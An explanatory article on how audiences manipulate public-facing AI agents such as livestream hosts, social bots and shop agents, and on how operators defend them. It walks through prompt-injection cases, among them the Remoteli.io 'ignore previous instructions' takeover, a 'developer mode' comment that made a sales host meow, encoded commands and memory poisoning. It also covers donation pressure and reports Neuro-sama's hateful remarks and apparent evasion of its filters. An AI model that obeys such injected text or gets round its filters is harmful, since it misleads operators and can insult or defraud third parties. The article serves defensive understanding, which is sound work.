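# How audiences manipulate public-facing AI agents, and how operators defend them

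## What is a public-facing AI agent, and why can its audience steer it?

A public-facing AI agent is an AI system that can act on messages from strangers by speaking in public, posting, spending money or using other software. Some host livestreams and talk with viewers. Others answer social media posts, run shops, raise money for charity or hold a cryptocurrency wallet. Each relies on a large language model, a program that produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, sets its instructions and is responsible for what it does. The audience is everyone else whose text, speech, images or money can reach it.

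*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model combined with other parts, such as planning, memory and tools. Tools are functions the model can call to act outside the conversation, so a stranger who misleads an agent may cause it to make a payment, whereas misleading a plain chatbot only produces bad text. A public agent also works for one party while talking to others. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares it to a customer-service worker who wants to act for an employer but hears all day from outsiders, some of whom are lying.

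### From the chat box to the microphone

Suppose a charity runs an agent that hosts a fundraising stream in a synthetic voice, and a viewer asks it to wish a sister happy birthday. The streaming site sends the message and the viewer's display name to a program that the operator runs. That program builds a text for the model. The text includes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions (who the host is, what the charity does, what the host must never discuss). It also includes descriptions of the available tools, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, and the newest chat messages. Wang and colleagues call this step prompt assembling. The finished text is the model's context, the only input it has when it writes a reply.

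The program also labels each piece with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system (messages from OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application, here the operator), user, assistant (the model's earlier output) and tool. Software then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model works out a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

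The program sends a reply meant for the viewers to a speech synthesiser, which speaks the greeting to the sister. If the reply names a tool, the program runs that tool instead. For example, if the viewer had asked how much the stream had raised, the model might call a function that looks up the total. The program would run the function, add the answer to the context and call the model again, repeating this loop until the model marked the end of its turn. OpenAI warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. A payment can be as hard to reverse, and so, in practice, can a sentence spoken live to several thousand people.

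The viewer chose every character of that message, and probably the display name too. The operator's program can identify which channel the words came through, but it can pass that information to the model only by adding labels to the same text.

### One sequence of tokens

SQL injection is an older, similar problem in computer security. A website that looks up a customer sends its database a command, written in the language SQL, that contains the customer's name. If the program joins the command and the name into one piece of text, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the command and the name separately, so that the database never executes the name.

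In 2022, programmers were building products on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, by joining instructions and strangers' text in the same way. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named this weakness prompt injection, the name it still has, and wished for the same fix, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In an April 2023 update, he wrote that separate slots now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models.

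Instructions are harder to separate from data in a language model than in a database, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database executes commands and stores values in different operations, so engineers can keep them apart. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens before it, and the operator's rules and the viewer's message influence that prediction in the same way. Operators can't simply block outside text, because a host that answers questions has to let the question change the answer. David C concludes that the model is an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged party can persuade to use its privileges on that party's behalf.

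Role labels are meant to supply the missing boundary, and developers train models to rank instructions by role, which makes manipulation less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly the labels affect four models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a small classifier to identify the label from that activity. Only the label varied, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. If labels determined how the models represented text, the classifier should have identified those words as tool output. Instead, it identified them as user text, with an average probability between 76% and 88% depending on the model, and the probability for tool output never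 passed 20%.

The models seem to infer who is speaking largely from how the words sound, which an attacker controls. Even just stating that the next lines came from the user made the models internally register them more strongly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, commands that registered least as user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those that registered most as user text succeeded 70% of the time.

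These measurements come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may distinguish roles better. A model that mistakes the source of a text also does not always obey it. When Ye and colleagues planted an ordinary fake user command in a web page, all but one of the models they tried ignored it at least 98% of the time. They suggest that the models had learnt to recognise familiar attacks, which is a different skill from knowing where a piece of text came from and gives less protection against unfamiliar attacks. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

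### Injection, jailbreaks and plain persuasion

Prompt injection happens when a model obeys text from someone without authority as if its operator had written it. In direct injection, the attacker sends that text to the agent. For example, a viewer types a message disguised as a notice from the stream's technical staff, telling the AI host to read out its system prompt, and the host complies. In indirect injection, the text is hidden in material that the agent fetches or is shown. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no direct access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

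A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its training or rules forbid. For example, a viewer who claims no authority might ask the host to play a villain in a story, then have the villain explain how to make a poison. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection, since pretending to be the operator is one way to get forbidden material. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the text impersonates a more trusted role.

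People can manipulate an agent through ordinary persuasion, without forging a command or asking for forbidden content. For example, a customer falsely tells a shop's agent that a refund never arrived, and the agent pays it again. The agent follows only its operator's instructions, but it acts on a false claim. Even if engineers found a way to separate instructions from data perfectly, it would not prevent this, because the customer's claim is data that the agent is supposed to take into account.

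In practice attackers mix these methods, so the finer distinctions between them matter less than their overlap. OpenAI reports that the most effective injections now look more like social engineering than a direct order to ignore all previous instructions. One example from 2025 was an email written as a friendly follow-up to a meeting. Among plausible office tasks, it included a request to send an employee's details to an outside address, and in testing it worked half the time. OpenAI argues that to catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

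Sources define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes a user who types a command to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues include that case under direct injection. The broader definition fits public agents better, because a viewer who types into the chat is an outsider to the operator.

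### What an audience member may decide

An agent that summarises web pages should ignore any instructions in them, though it may sometimes fail to. A livestream host can't follow the same rule, because its job includes acting on some requests from strangers. If a viewer writes "Sing something", the right response may well be to sing. A host that treated every chat message only as data to report on would avoid many attacks, but it would be useless as a host.

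Whether the agent should go along with a message depends on whether the sender has the authority to decide the matter, not on whether the message is phrased as a command, a question or a statement. Viewers may choose the topic, ask for a joke or request a song, but they may not rewrite the host's rules, spend the charity's money or give the host a new purpose. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a customer who has stored preferences for a shop's agent, asking it to thank them for shopping at the end of each reply and to give them whatever shipping discount they request. The shop has told its agent to let these preferences shape only its style, so the agent should thank the customer and charge for shipping.

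*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, uses much the same ordering as OpenAI. It places the model company's own rules above everyone, with three levels of trust below them.

| Source of the text | What it may settle | OpenAI's name for it | Anthropic's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's rules, goals, tools and spending | Developer | Operator |
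| Audience member | Requests within the limits the operator has set | User | User |
| Fetched material, such as web pages, documents and search results | Nothing by default; the agent treats it as information | No authority | Conversational input |

A person's place in this order depends on the channel they use, not on who they claim to be. Anthropic classes people as operators or users by their role in the conversation, and tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic. The agent should therefore treat a charity director who types into the public chat as a viewer.

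This scheme suits a crowd less well than a single customer. If the operator's program passes every line of chat to the model as a plain user message, every viewer gets a user's authority. Under OpenAI's rules, a later message also overrides an earlier one at the same level. That is sensible when one person changes their mind, but when two hundred strangers share the channel, any of them can cancel what another has asked for. A tidier option is to pass the chat lines as quoted text, which has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. The operator must then state in the system prompt which requests the host may take from the chat.

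Either way, the levels describe how the model should behave. The model still has to use judgement to apply them to a single stream of tokens, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

### What attackers want

Many want a laugh, as did the users behind the first well-known takeover of a public agent. In September 2022, Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, had a Twitter bot running on GPT-3 that replied to posts mentioning remote work. Users found that the bot would obey a post that mentioned remote work and then told it to ignore what came before and say something else. According to Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*, they got it to take the blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and to announce that "we" would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The bot also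 revealed its instructions, in a reply that Willison reproduced, which were to be upbeat about remote work and to write as "we". Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that hundreds of people tried the trick, which took no programming, before the bot shut down. Willison told the outlet that such an exploit probably does little harm when only the person who asked for the output sees it, but this bot's replies were public and went out under a company's name.

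Attackers may also simply want the agent to say something embarrassing, because they have a grudge against the operator or want to sell a screenshot. Others want money or goods. The *Model Spec* includes an example in which a customer orders a car dealer's agent to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. Some want secrets, such as the system prompt. Willison pointed out that a carefully written system prompt may be the most valuable part of a small company's product. A leaked prompt also helps people plan further attacks. Other people only want to use up the agent's time. Every token costs the operator money, and a host busy with one viewer's endless task neglects the other viewers.

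Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found most of these aims in instructions that people had hidden in real web pages for AI systems to read. The harmless ones were meant to make any visiting model produce a flan recipe or repeat a nonsense word thousands of times. More serious ones were meant to get a job applicant rated as extremely qualified, trigger payments, extract a company's contact data or delete databases. The company ranks the attempts by the attacker's intent because it could seldom see whether an attack had worked. Its most detailed case is a scam advertisement with hidden text telling AI reviewers to approve it, and it knew of no confirmed success against a working review system. The findings are therefore much better evidence of what people attempt than of whether they succeed.

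What an audience can get from an agent depends mostly on the agent's tools. OpenAI describes an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the model, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands. A public agent cannot close off the source, because it has to take input from strangers, but sinks vary widely between agents. Remoteli.io's bot could only post replies, so that was the worst anyone could make it do. For an agent with tools, David C advises operators to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. If the agent has a wallet, that means spending as much as the wallet allows.

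## In what ways do audiences try to manipulate these agents?

An agent's tools limit what an attack can achieve, but people attack the same agent in very different ways. Most attempts can be described by the channel the message came through, the tactic the sender used to make the agent comply, the target, and the number of people behind it. It helps to consider these separately because an operator can close a channel, or remove a target by taking away a tool, but can't choose which tactics strangers try or how many strangers turn up.

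### Channels

Live chat is free and moves fast, so on a busy stream the operator's program may pass on only some of the lines. A paid message, which is text that a viewer attaches to a payment, usually gets past that selection because the platform displays it prominently or reads it out. A gift may come with no message, but the giver's display name, or the name of a token sent to the agent's wallet, is still text that a stranger wrote. On social media, strangers write to the agent in public posts and it replies in public, as Remoteli.io's bot did. Emails can contain long documents and hidden text. On the phone, software often transcribes the caller's words and passes them to the model as text.

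Stored memory is the least obvious channel, because the attacker may have left long before the agent reads the message. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that began with an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. An instruction in the document made Copilot write the summary the user had asked for and then ask whether it had been helpful. Either answer caused Copilot to save a malicious instruction to memory, where it influenced later conversations.

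### Levers

In a command override, the sender tells the model to drop its instructions and follow new ones. In a false claim of authority, the sender pretends to be someone entitled to give orders, such as a developer or the charity's director. In role-play, the sender asks the model to play a character who would do the forbidden thing.

Attackers can disguise the text of an instruction so that a filter, a person or the model, despite its training, may not recognise it. Chang and colleagues describe a PDF of setup instructions that a user asked Claude to follow on a computer. Claude rejected a destructive command written in plain text, but the attack succeeded when the command was encoded and the PDF included instructions to decode and run it.

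Other tactics would also work on a human host. A viewer may tell a sad story, true or false, or suggest that a payment has earned them a favour. They can also repeat a request until the agent gives in, or make it look as if the whole audience wants it.

### Targets and attackers

People may try to control what an agent says or get it to reveal secrets, such as its system prompt. They may seek money transfers, refunds, discounts or goods, or try to change the agent's goals so that it spends time on something other than its job. Some try to alter its memory so that the effect lasts. Attackers can also use the agent against third parties, for example by having it insult a named person or give out a customer's address.

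An attack uses the lever of numbers when it works by making a demand look popular, regardless of how many people take part. One person can do this with fifty accounts. When hundreds of people tried to take over Remoteli.io's bot, each post worked or failed by itself, so they were using command overrides.

Chang and colleagues label an attack by its author's intent, not by the agent's response, because the same model may comply on one run and refuse on the next. The same rule works for these four questions, so a failed attempt to empty a wallet still counts as an attack on money.

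### The shopping host that meowed

AI salespeople have appeared in large numbers on Chinese shopping livestreams since 2022. Early ones answered viewers with lines written in advance. Vendors later connected them to language models so they could compose a reply to each comment as it came in. Viewers could then change what the AI salespeople said through their comments.

Koebler and Yang (2025), in 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts*, report that a series of AI hosts malfunctioned around June 2025 after viewers posted prompt injections in the live comments. In one example that went viral, a host selling spa packages read out a comment that invoked "developer mode", told it that it was a catgirl and ordered it to meow a hundred times. It meowed continuously for 46 seconds, then went straight back to its sales script.

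One attacker changed what the host said with a single comment in the live chat. Speech was probably all that the comment could affect, because hosts of this kind, such as those from the Shanghai company PLTFRM, describe products, greet viewers and answer questions. The host's quick return to the script suggests that the comment changed only one reply, while a separate program kept the sales pitch running.

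It is harder to tell which tactic worked here, because the comment combined three. It invoked "developer mode" to claim an authority that viewers don't have, cast the agent as a catgirl, and ordered it to meow instead of following its sales script. A plain request to meow might have worked too.

The 404 Media article came out in August 2025, after the incident had spread online. It doesn't name the shop or the company that supplied the host, or report any changes vendors made afterwards. The case is good evidence that a stranger could redirect a commercial host with one line of text, but it doesn't show how hard the fault was to fix.

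### Published classifications

Chang and colleagues sort indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions with two values each. They include a dimension only if changing its value affects which defences can work. They also argue that nobody can classify an instruction without its context. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send a finished report to some address. An agent summarising the document should treat that instruction as content. If the user had asked it to follow the document's steps, sending the report would be part of the job.

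The scheme suits an assistant that serves one user. It applies to the meowing comment only if the host's sales pitch counts as the user's task and the shop treats viewers' comments as an untrusted source.

| Dimension | The two values | The meowing comment |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy trusts the source, or does not | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One input contains the whole attack, or several inputs combine | One input |
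| Visibility | A user can see the instruction, or it is hidden | Visible |
| Interpretability | A reader understands it directly, or has to decode it | Direct |
| Conditionality | It applies at once, or only if a stated condition holds | At once |
| Agent state | It leaves memory and settings alone, or changes them | Leaves them alone |
| Topic | It concerns the task, or something else | Something else |
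| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Content only |
| Original task | It disrupts the task, or lets the agent finish it | Disrupts it |

Chang and colleagues also labelled the attacks in nine benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing defences. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks that are visible, directly readable, unconditional and contained in one input, and that have no effect on memory. The meowing comment had all five properties, so it is the kind of attack that researchers test most. They test unusual combinations much less, and 19 of the 144 possible pairs of values from two different dimensions appear in none of the nine benchmarks.

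These gaps can make a model look safer than it is. The team took 40 attacks on an office agent, all of which failed against GPT-5.6-Luna. They then had another model rewrite each attack so that it depended on a condition, concerned the user's own task and changed only the content of the agent's actions. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded. The sample is small, but both rounds used the same model and office setting.

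None of the nine labels covers the sender's claim to a developer's authority, which is the most informative part of the meowing comment for a public agent. The labels also don't cover pity, payment or repetition. The scheme excludes direct instructions from users, which is how many hosts receive their chat. If the operator instead passes the chat to the model as quoted text, the scheme applies, but every viewer gets the same "untrusted" label. Fragmentation comes closest to describing a crowd, but it refers to a single attacker who planned how the pieces would fit together.

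Chang and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and they suggest that later versions could record whether an attack arrives as text, image or audio, and whether it spreads between agents. The four questions also don't cover whether an instruction takes effect only under a certain condition or is split into several pieces. An operator whose agent reads email or web pages will need both schemes.

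OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, defines prompt injection much more broadly. According to SC Media, its definition covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Its 2023 version dealt mainly with jailbreaks, while the 2025 version distinguishes more clearly between direct and indirect injection. OWASP also warns that instructions can be hidden in images that accompany harmless text, which matters for an AI host that looks at pictures from viewers.

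This definition is broad enough to include a sad story or a crowd, but it doesn't help an operator tell them apart. It also depends heavily on the word "unintended". The operator of a live entertainer may well want the audience to push the host into something nobody planned, so the definition needs a way to distinguish attacks from unplanned behavior the operator welcomes.

### When steering becomes manipulation

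Viewers can distract an agent from its job without tricking it. Suppose a viewer of the charity stream politely suggests that the host rank everything the chat has cooked that week. The host agrees, viewers enjoy it, and more of them join in. An hour later, nobody has mentioned the charity. No one lied, claimed authority or asked for anything forbidden, and viewers are allowed to choose the topic. A filter that looks for attacks would flag none of the messages.

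In both this case and cruder ones, the test is whether the operator would still want the agent to comply if they knew who was asking, what that person wanted and what the consequences would be. If they would, the viewer is taking part in the show. If they wouldn't, and the sender relied on the agent not knowing the truth, the sender is manipulating the agent. Some people openly make requests that the operator would refuse, such as an honest plea for a refund that the shop's policy rules out. The agent should decline these, but the customer isn't manipulating it.

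The spa shop probably would not have given up 46 seconds of selling for a viewer who admitted to not being a developer, so that comment was manipulation. The same words would be participation on a comedy stream whose operator enjoys such interruptions. The cooking game passes the test at first but fails once it crowds out the fundraising, although the viewer who proposed it did nothing wrong. The test therefore has to count what the operator loses from everything the agent has already agreed to, not just from the latest request.

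The test works only if the operator has decided what they want, and many won't have until something goes wrong. A live host also can't stop to ask them, so the test is more useful for writing the system prompt or reviewing an incident than for judging a message as it arrives.

### Provocation as part of the show

Some viewers would object that provoking the agent is the entertainment. The best evidence for their view comes from Neuro-sama, an AI streamer on Twitch whose developer goes by Vedal. For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of its fans about what first attracted them. Fun interaction between the community and the AI was important or very important to 92% of them, and the unpredictable atmosphere was to 90%. One of the 12 fans they interviewed mentioned Neuro-sama's ability to get round its filters.

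The team also used a language model to sort the chat from about 20 hours of Neuro-sama's streams, where viewers sent more than seven messages a second. Questions and commands formed the largest category, at 26%, while simple reactions dominated on two similar channels with human performers. Among paid messages to Neuro-sama, 85% tried to direct the show, whereas most of those to the human performers responded to something that had already happened. Ye, Chen and colleagues conclude that fans pay for "a handle on content generation". Blocking every attempt to steer such a host would block much of what its audience came for.

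The figures show that fans want to steer the show, but not necessarily that they want to manipulate it. The category of questions and commands includes many innocent questions, and a paid message asking what the host remembers about the sender counts as an attempt to direct the show. Only 45% of the fans saw Neuro-sama as a program to test and explore, while 70% saw it as a virtual friend. The sample also leans towards devoted fans. The researchers recruited largely through fan groups, and over half of the respondents watched almost daily, so people who drop in only to cause trouble are probably missing.

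*Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) analysed 1,891 comments on a YouTube channel of clips of Neuro-sama, an AI streamer. Viewers liked seeing it push boundaries, but some thought that constant approval was encouraging it to be more ruthless. About 14% of the comments concerned failures to control its behaviour, and several described filters that it seemed to get round. These are viewers' impressions, not measurements of the system, but the risk to the operator is real. In early 2023, Twitch temporarily banned Neuro-sama for "hateful conduct" after it made remarks including scepticism about the Holocaust.

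If an operator invites viewers to make a fool of the host, the viewers who do so are participating. But the operator can't consent for the people a hateful remark insults or waive the platform's rules, so its approval isn't enough to make an attack on a third party acceptable.

### The main attack types

Most attempts fit one of these types, and many combine several.

| Attack type | Usual channel | Lever | Usual target | Attackers |
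|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to drop the instructions | Chat, public reply | Command override | Speech | One; others often copy it |
| False staff or developer message | Chat, email, phone call | Claimed authority | Speech, money | One |
| Hidden or encoded instruction | Email, public reply | Disguised text | Speech, money, third parties | One |
| Role-play jailbreak | Chat, public reply | Role-play | Speech | One |
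| False hardship story | Chat, email, phone call | Pity | Money | One |
| Donation-triggered request | Paid message, gift | Payment | Speech, goals and time | One or many |
| Persistent asking | Chat, public reply | Repetition | Any | One |
| Coordinated pressure | Chat, public reply | Numbers | Speech, goals and time | Many, or one with many accounts |
| Memory poisoning | Chat or email, then stored memory | Disguised text, claimed authority | Memory | One |
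| Polite distraction | Chat | None beyond asking | Goals and time | One or many |

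## What happens when a donation comes with a request?

A viewer can ask an AI host for something in the chat for free, or send the same request with a donation of a few dollars. The payment changes how the software handles the request, and it may also change what the viewer, the rest of the audience and the operator expect the host to do.

### From payment to prompt

Suppose a viewer of the charity stream gives $5 and types a message asking the host to sing. *Audience Generated Content Management* (Cyrek and Popiolek, 2024) explains that YouTube's Super Chat and Twitch's "bits", which are the platforms' own donation systems, attach the viewer's account name, which the platform has already screened. Streamers can also use outside donation services, where donors type a name each time they give and can choose almost anything, including another donor's name.

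The service takes the money, replaces any words the streamer has blocked with asterisks, and puts the donation in a queue, since several may arrive together. When the donation's turn comes, the name, amount and message appear on screen with a sound. Streamers can assign different sounds to different amounts, so they recognise a large donation without looking. If the streamer uses text-to-speech, a synthetic voice then reads the message to the whole audience.

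A human host hears the message and decides what to do. With an AI host, the operator's program first has to add the donor's name, the amount and the message to the model's context, ideally labeled as a donation. The host may then repeat them in its reply.

The donor's words therefore reach the public through both the donation alert and the model's reply, and the model controls only its reply. Declining to repeat a slur achieves little if the alert has already read it aloud. Cyrek and Popiolek saw donors send phrases that looked harmless in writing but sounded racist when spoken. Such a phrase can pass a filter that checks spelling and can get the channel banned.

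An operator who filters only the message will also miss content in other parts of the donation. Some donors who ran out of space began their message in the name field. Others may use the amount to convey a meaning. A donation of $14.88 can refer to 14/88, a white supremacist code, although a payment service's fee can produce the same figure by accident.

A stranger can be much less certain of reaching the host through ordinary chat than through a paid message, which stays in the queue until the software shows it. A chat message that the host misses is lost.

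A donation also seems to leave the host owing something. A YouTube product manager has advised streamers to thank donors aloud by name, and Cyrek and Popiolek describe this as good manners on a livestream. The streamers they watched often reminded viewers that donations were voluntary and that it was unfair to expect anything in return, which suggests that some donors did expect something.

### Six uses of money

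A donation can simply be a way to pay for getting a message to an audience. An employee of the advertising agency Ogilvy sent Twitch streamers donations of $5 or less with messages containing Burger King offers, which the streamers' text-to-speech software read aloud. According to Batchelor, in *Burger King's ad agency frustrates Twitch streamers with "predatory" stunt*, the agency then made a video of the streamers' reactions. One asked whether Burger King was going to sponsor him. Another streamer, AnneMunition, said that companies did this on her streams almost every month. The advertiser didn't need the streamers' consent, because the software broadcast the adverts before they could respond. Freysa, an agent guarding a pot of prize money, required payment for every message people sent it.

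A donor may instead want to pay for a particular action. Cyrek and Popiolek saw donors press streamers to drink alcohol, behave sexually on camera, play a particular game or keep streaming past the announced end. Many paid requests are harmless, and an operator may gladly sell a song for $5. Problems start when the donor decides what is for sale, so some operators might prefer a fixed menu of paid actions.

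A viewer who promises a donation if the host does something doesn't have to pay first, and the host can't hold a stranger to the promise. The viewer can offer the charity $100 if the host sings, wait for the song, and then leave or ask for another one instead of paying.

Falsely claiming to have paid is even cheaper. A viewer might type in the chat that they gave $200 an hour ago and are still waiting for their song, or format the message to look like a donation alert. The model receives only text in both cases, but the operator's program can check the claim against the donation service's records. Those records give less protection when the payment is real but the name is false, as when someone gives $1 under the name of a regular and generous donor.

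Strangers can also give an agent an asset that changes what it is allowed to do or what it stands to gain. For example, a membership token sent to the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, changed its permissions. Truth Terminal, described below, is the best-known case of a gift changing what an agent stood to gain.

Finally, a donor can give by card, get what they asked for, and dispute the payment with their bank weeks later. The operator can lose the money and can't take back a song or an insult that the host has already broadcast. The loss is worse if the agent has spent the donation by then. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually final, so this is mainly a risk with cards and similar payments.

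These uses need different checks. A payment record can expose a false claim, but it can't show whether a card donor will later dispute the charge or whether the requested act was acceptable.

### How human streamers refuse

Human streamers faced most of these problems before AI hosts existed. Between 2019 and 2022, Cyrek and Popiolek watched 434 streams by ten gaming streamers in Poland, Romania, the Netherlands and the United States, and recorded how the streamers reacted to unwanted donations.

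Often the streamers chose not to read the message aloud, thank the donor or answer the question. A few left a donor out of a ranking of the most generous supporters, although this works only if the streamer compiles the ranking by hand. One streamer used leading donors' names as the keywords for entering prize draws during broadcasts, but skipped donors who had sent unwanted messages. Donors are partly paying for recognition, so ignoring them takes away much of what they were trying to buy.

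Streamers also criticised donors, asked viewers to stop, muted the alert or removed it from the screen. Muting takes quick reactions, and a broadcast delay gives the streamer more time. Cyrek and Popiolek saw someone hide an alert by putting a window the same colour as the letters behind it. Lists of blocked words took less effort during the stream, but donors got round them by spacing out the letters or replacing some with numbers.

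Some nearly identical messages also arrived under different names, which suggested that one person was trying to look like many, though Cyrek and Popiolek couldn't confirm this without the donors' internet addresses. In a tactic they call the "turnaround", a donor opened with something friendly, so that the streamer had already begun to say thank you when the offensive part arrived.

Repeated requests often had innocent causes. Several viewers might ask about the same thing at once, so their donations would appear one after another in the queue. Other viewers had joined late and missed the answer. Some streamers who had clearly refused a request became tired or angry when it kept coming. An AI host won't get tired in that sense, but repetition can influence it for other reasons.

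An operator can easily copy the habit of withholding attention by having the program accept the money and show the donor's name without passing the message to the model. The turnaround tactic may work less well on an AI host, because the model receives the whole message before it replies. It would still work on a program that plays an automatic thank-you as soon as the money arrives.

The harder part is choosing which messages to ignore. One streamer had just told his viewers about a break-up and said he was blocking his former girlfriend's name in the chat. He was upset when a donation arrived signed with that name, although it might have been the donor's real name. A model would treat the name like any other unless someone had put the story in its context. It is also unclear which of the streamers' methods work best, because Cyrek and Popiolek observed what streamers did without measuring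 the results.

### What fans of an AI streamer notice

The comments Hu and Freeman analysed are better evidence about Neuro-sama's audience than about its donors. The researchers kept only comments of more than ten words, and the only one they quote about donations is from a viewer who found it "kind of cute" when Neuro-sama lagged while processing them. The study has no example of a viewer repeatedly paying an AI streamer for the same thing, so the human streams above are a better guide to that problem.

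The remark about lag fits a wider pattern. Neuro-sama's personality and relationships with other AI characters formed the largest theme, at 29% of the comments, and viewers tended to treat technical faults as part of that personality. They read random eye movements as attention and a badly timed blush as embarrassment. Viewers might therefore forgive an AI host for ignoring a paid request more readily than they would a human, who would seem rude. But the same habit makes fans poor at spotting trouble, because they may think the host is being funny when a donor's message has made it misbehave.

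A person beside the host then has to do the refusing. Commenters noticed that Vedal, Neuro-sama's developer, sometimes became too busy managing it during a stream. Hu and Freeman argue that this kind of manual control overloads the developer and interrupts the exchanges that viewers came to see. The developer also takes the blame. One commenter said that Vedal had received death threats from someone upset by what the AI had done. That is a single viewer's account, but it fits Hu and Freeman's broader point that an AI streamer can't take responsibility for hurting people, so its human creator has to.

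### Does an offer of money change what a model does?

The idea that models respond to money became popular through a social media post claiming that a promised tip produced better answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early test, begun in December 2023, in which researchers offered ChatGPT and Llama 2 tips of $1 to $1,000. More recent experiments have found little evidence that promised money makes models work better.

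Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Some prompts offered payment for each correct answer. The offer had no detectable effect on accuracy. The models already averaged 90% or better on four of the tasks, which left little room to improve, but they got only 25% of the sudokus right. Each model tried each task only 20 times under each prompt, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

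A promise to help a cause the model seems to prefer is closer to a charity donation. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted new choices 94% of the time. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

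The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, about what chance would give. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the reward the same and added a direct plea to do well, the version with the plea won 76.8%. These results suggest that, for a livestream host, the words in a paid message may matter more than the amount paid.

Smaller results are roughly consistent with this. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B reported more motivation before a task when the prompt mentioned money, but then scored slightly worse than it did without the prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models barely reacted when a prompt restated an existing goal as a performance measure. Incentives had more influence when researchers built them into the task's structure, for example as a penalty in a bargaining game.

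These experiments mostly measured the quality of acceptable work. A donor may instead want the host to break a rule, and a gift might influence that decision by creating a sense of debt. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether reciprocity, the human tendency to return favours, made three models more likely to comply with a forbidden request for help making controlled drugs. Appeals to reciprocity raised average compliance from 24% to 31%, one of the smallest effects among the seven persuasion principles they tested. The favour involved no money, but the result makes it risky to assume that a gift has no influence.

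It is risky to assume that models feel indebted in the way people do. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a technique that some psychologists explain by reciprocity. The requester asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less, and the other person may feel obliged to make a concession in return. Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked for it directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro granted it 1.7% of the time after a refusal, compared with 24.7% when asked directly. The requests were only for harsh opinions about types of institution, so the figures don't carry over to payments or dangerous acts. But they show that a tactic that works on people can make one model more likely to comply and another less likely.

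In a playful test with real money, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues (*AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*) offered eleven agents a card loaded with $5 and told them to spend it on whatever they liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity, though one of those three needed a human to complete the payment.

The refusals were mostly reactions to the card details. MiniMax 2.5 decided that the card was stolen, and an agent running GPT-5.1 advised the researchers to freeze it. Among the agents that donated, a ChatGPT agent with access to a security researcher's stored profile gave to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saying the choice suited the researcher's field. With memory switched off, the same kind of agent chose Doctors Without Borders. The second agent had much less information about the giver, and with only one trial of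 each, the difference could be due to chance. But the first agent's explanation shows that it was trying to please the person who supplied the money.

Cesarano and colleagues wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, and tested whether agents accept a gift, not whether they obey a donor. None of these experiments compared how a livestream host responds to a paid request and to the same request made for free. On this evidence, money seems more likely to work through the people and software around the model than by changing how the model itself responds.

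### Truth Terminal's bitcoin

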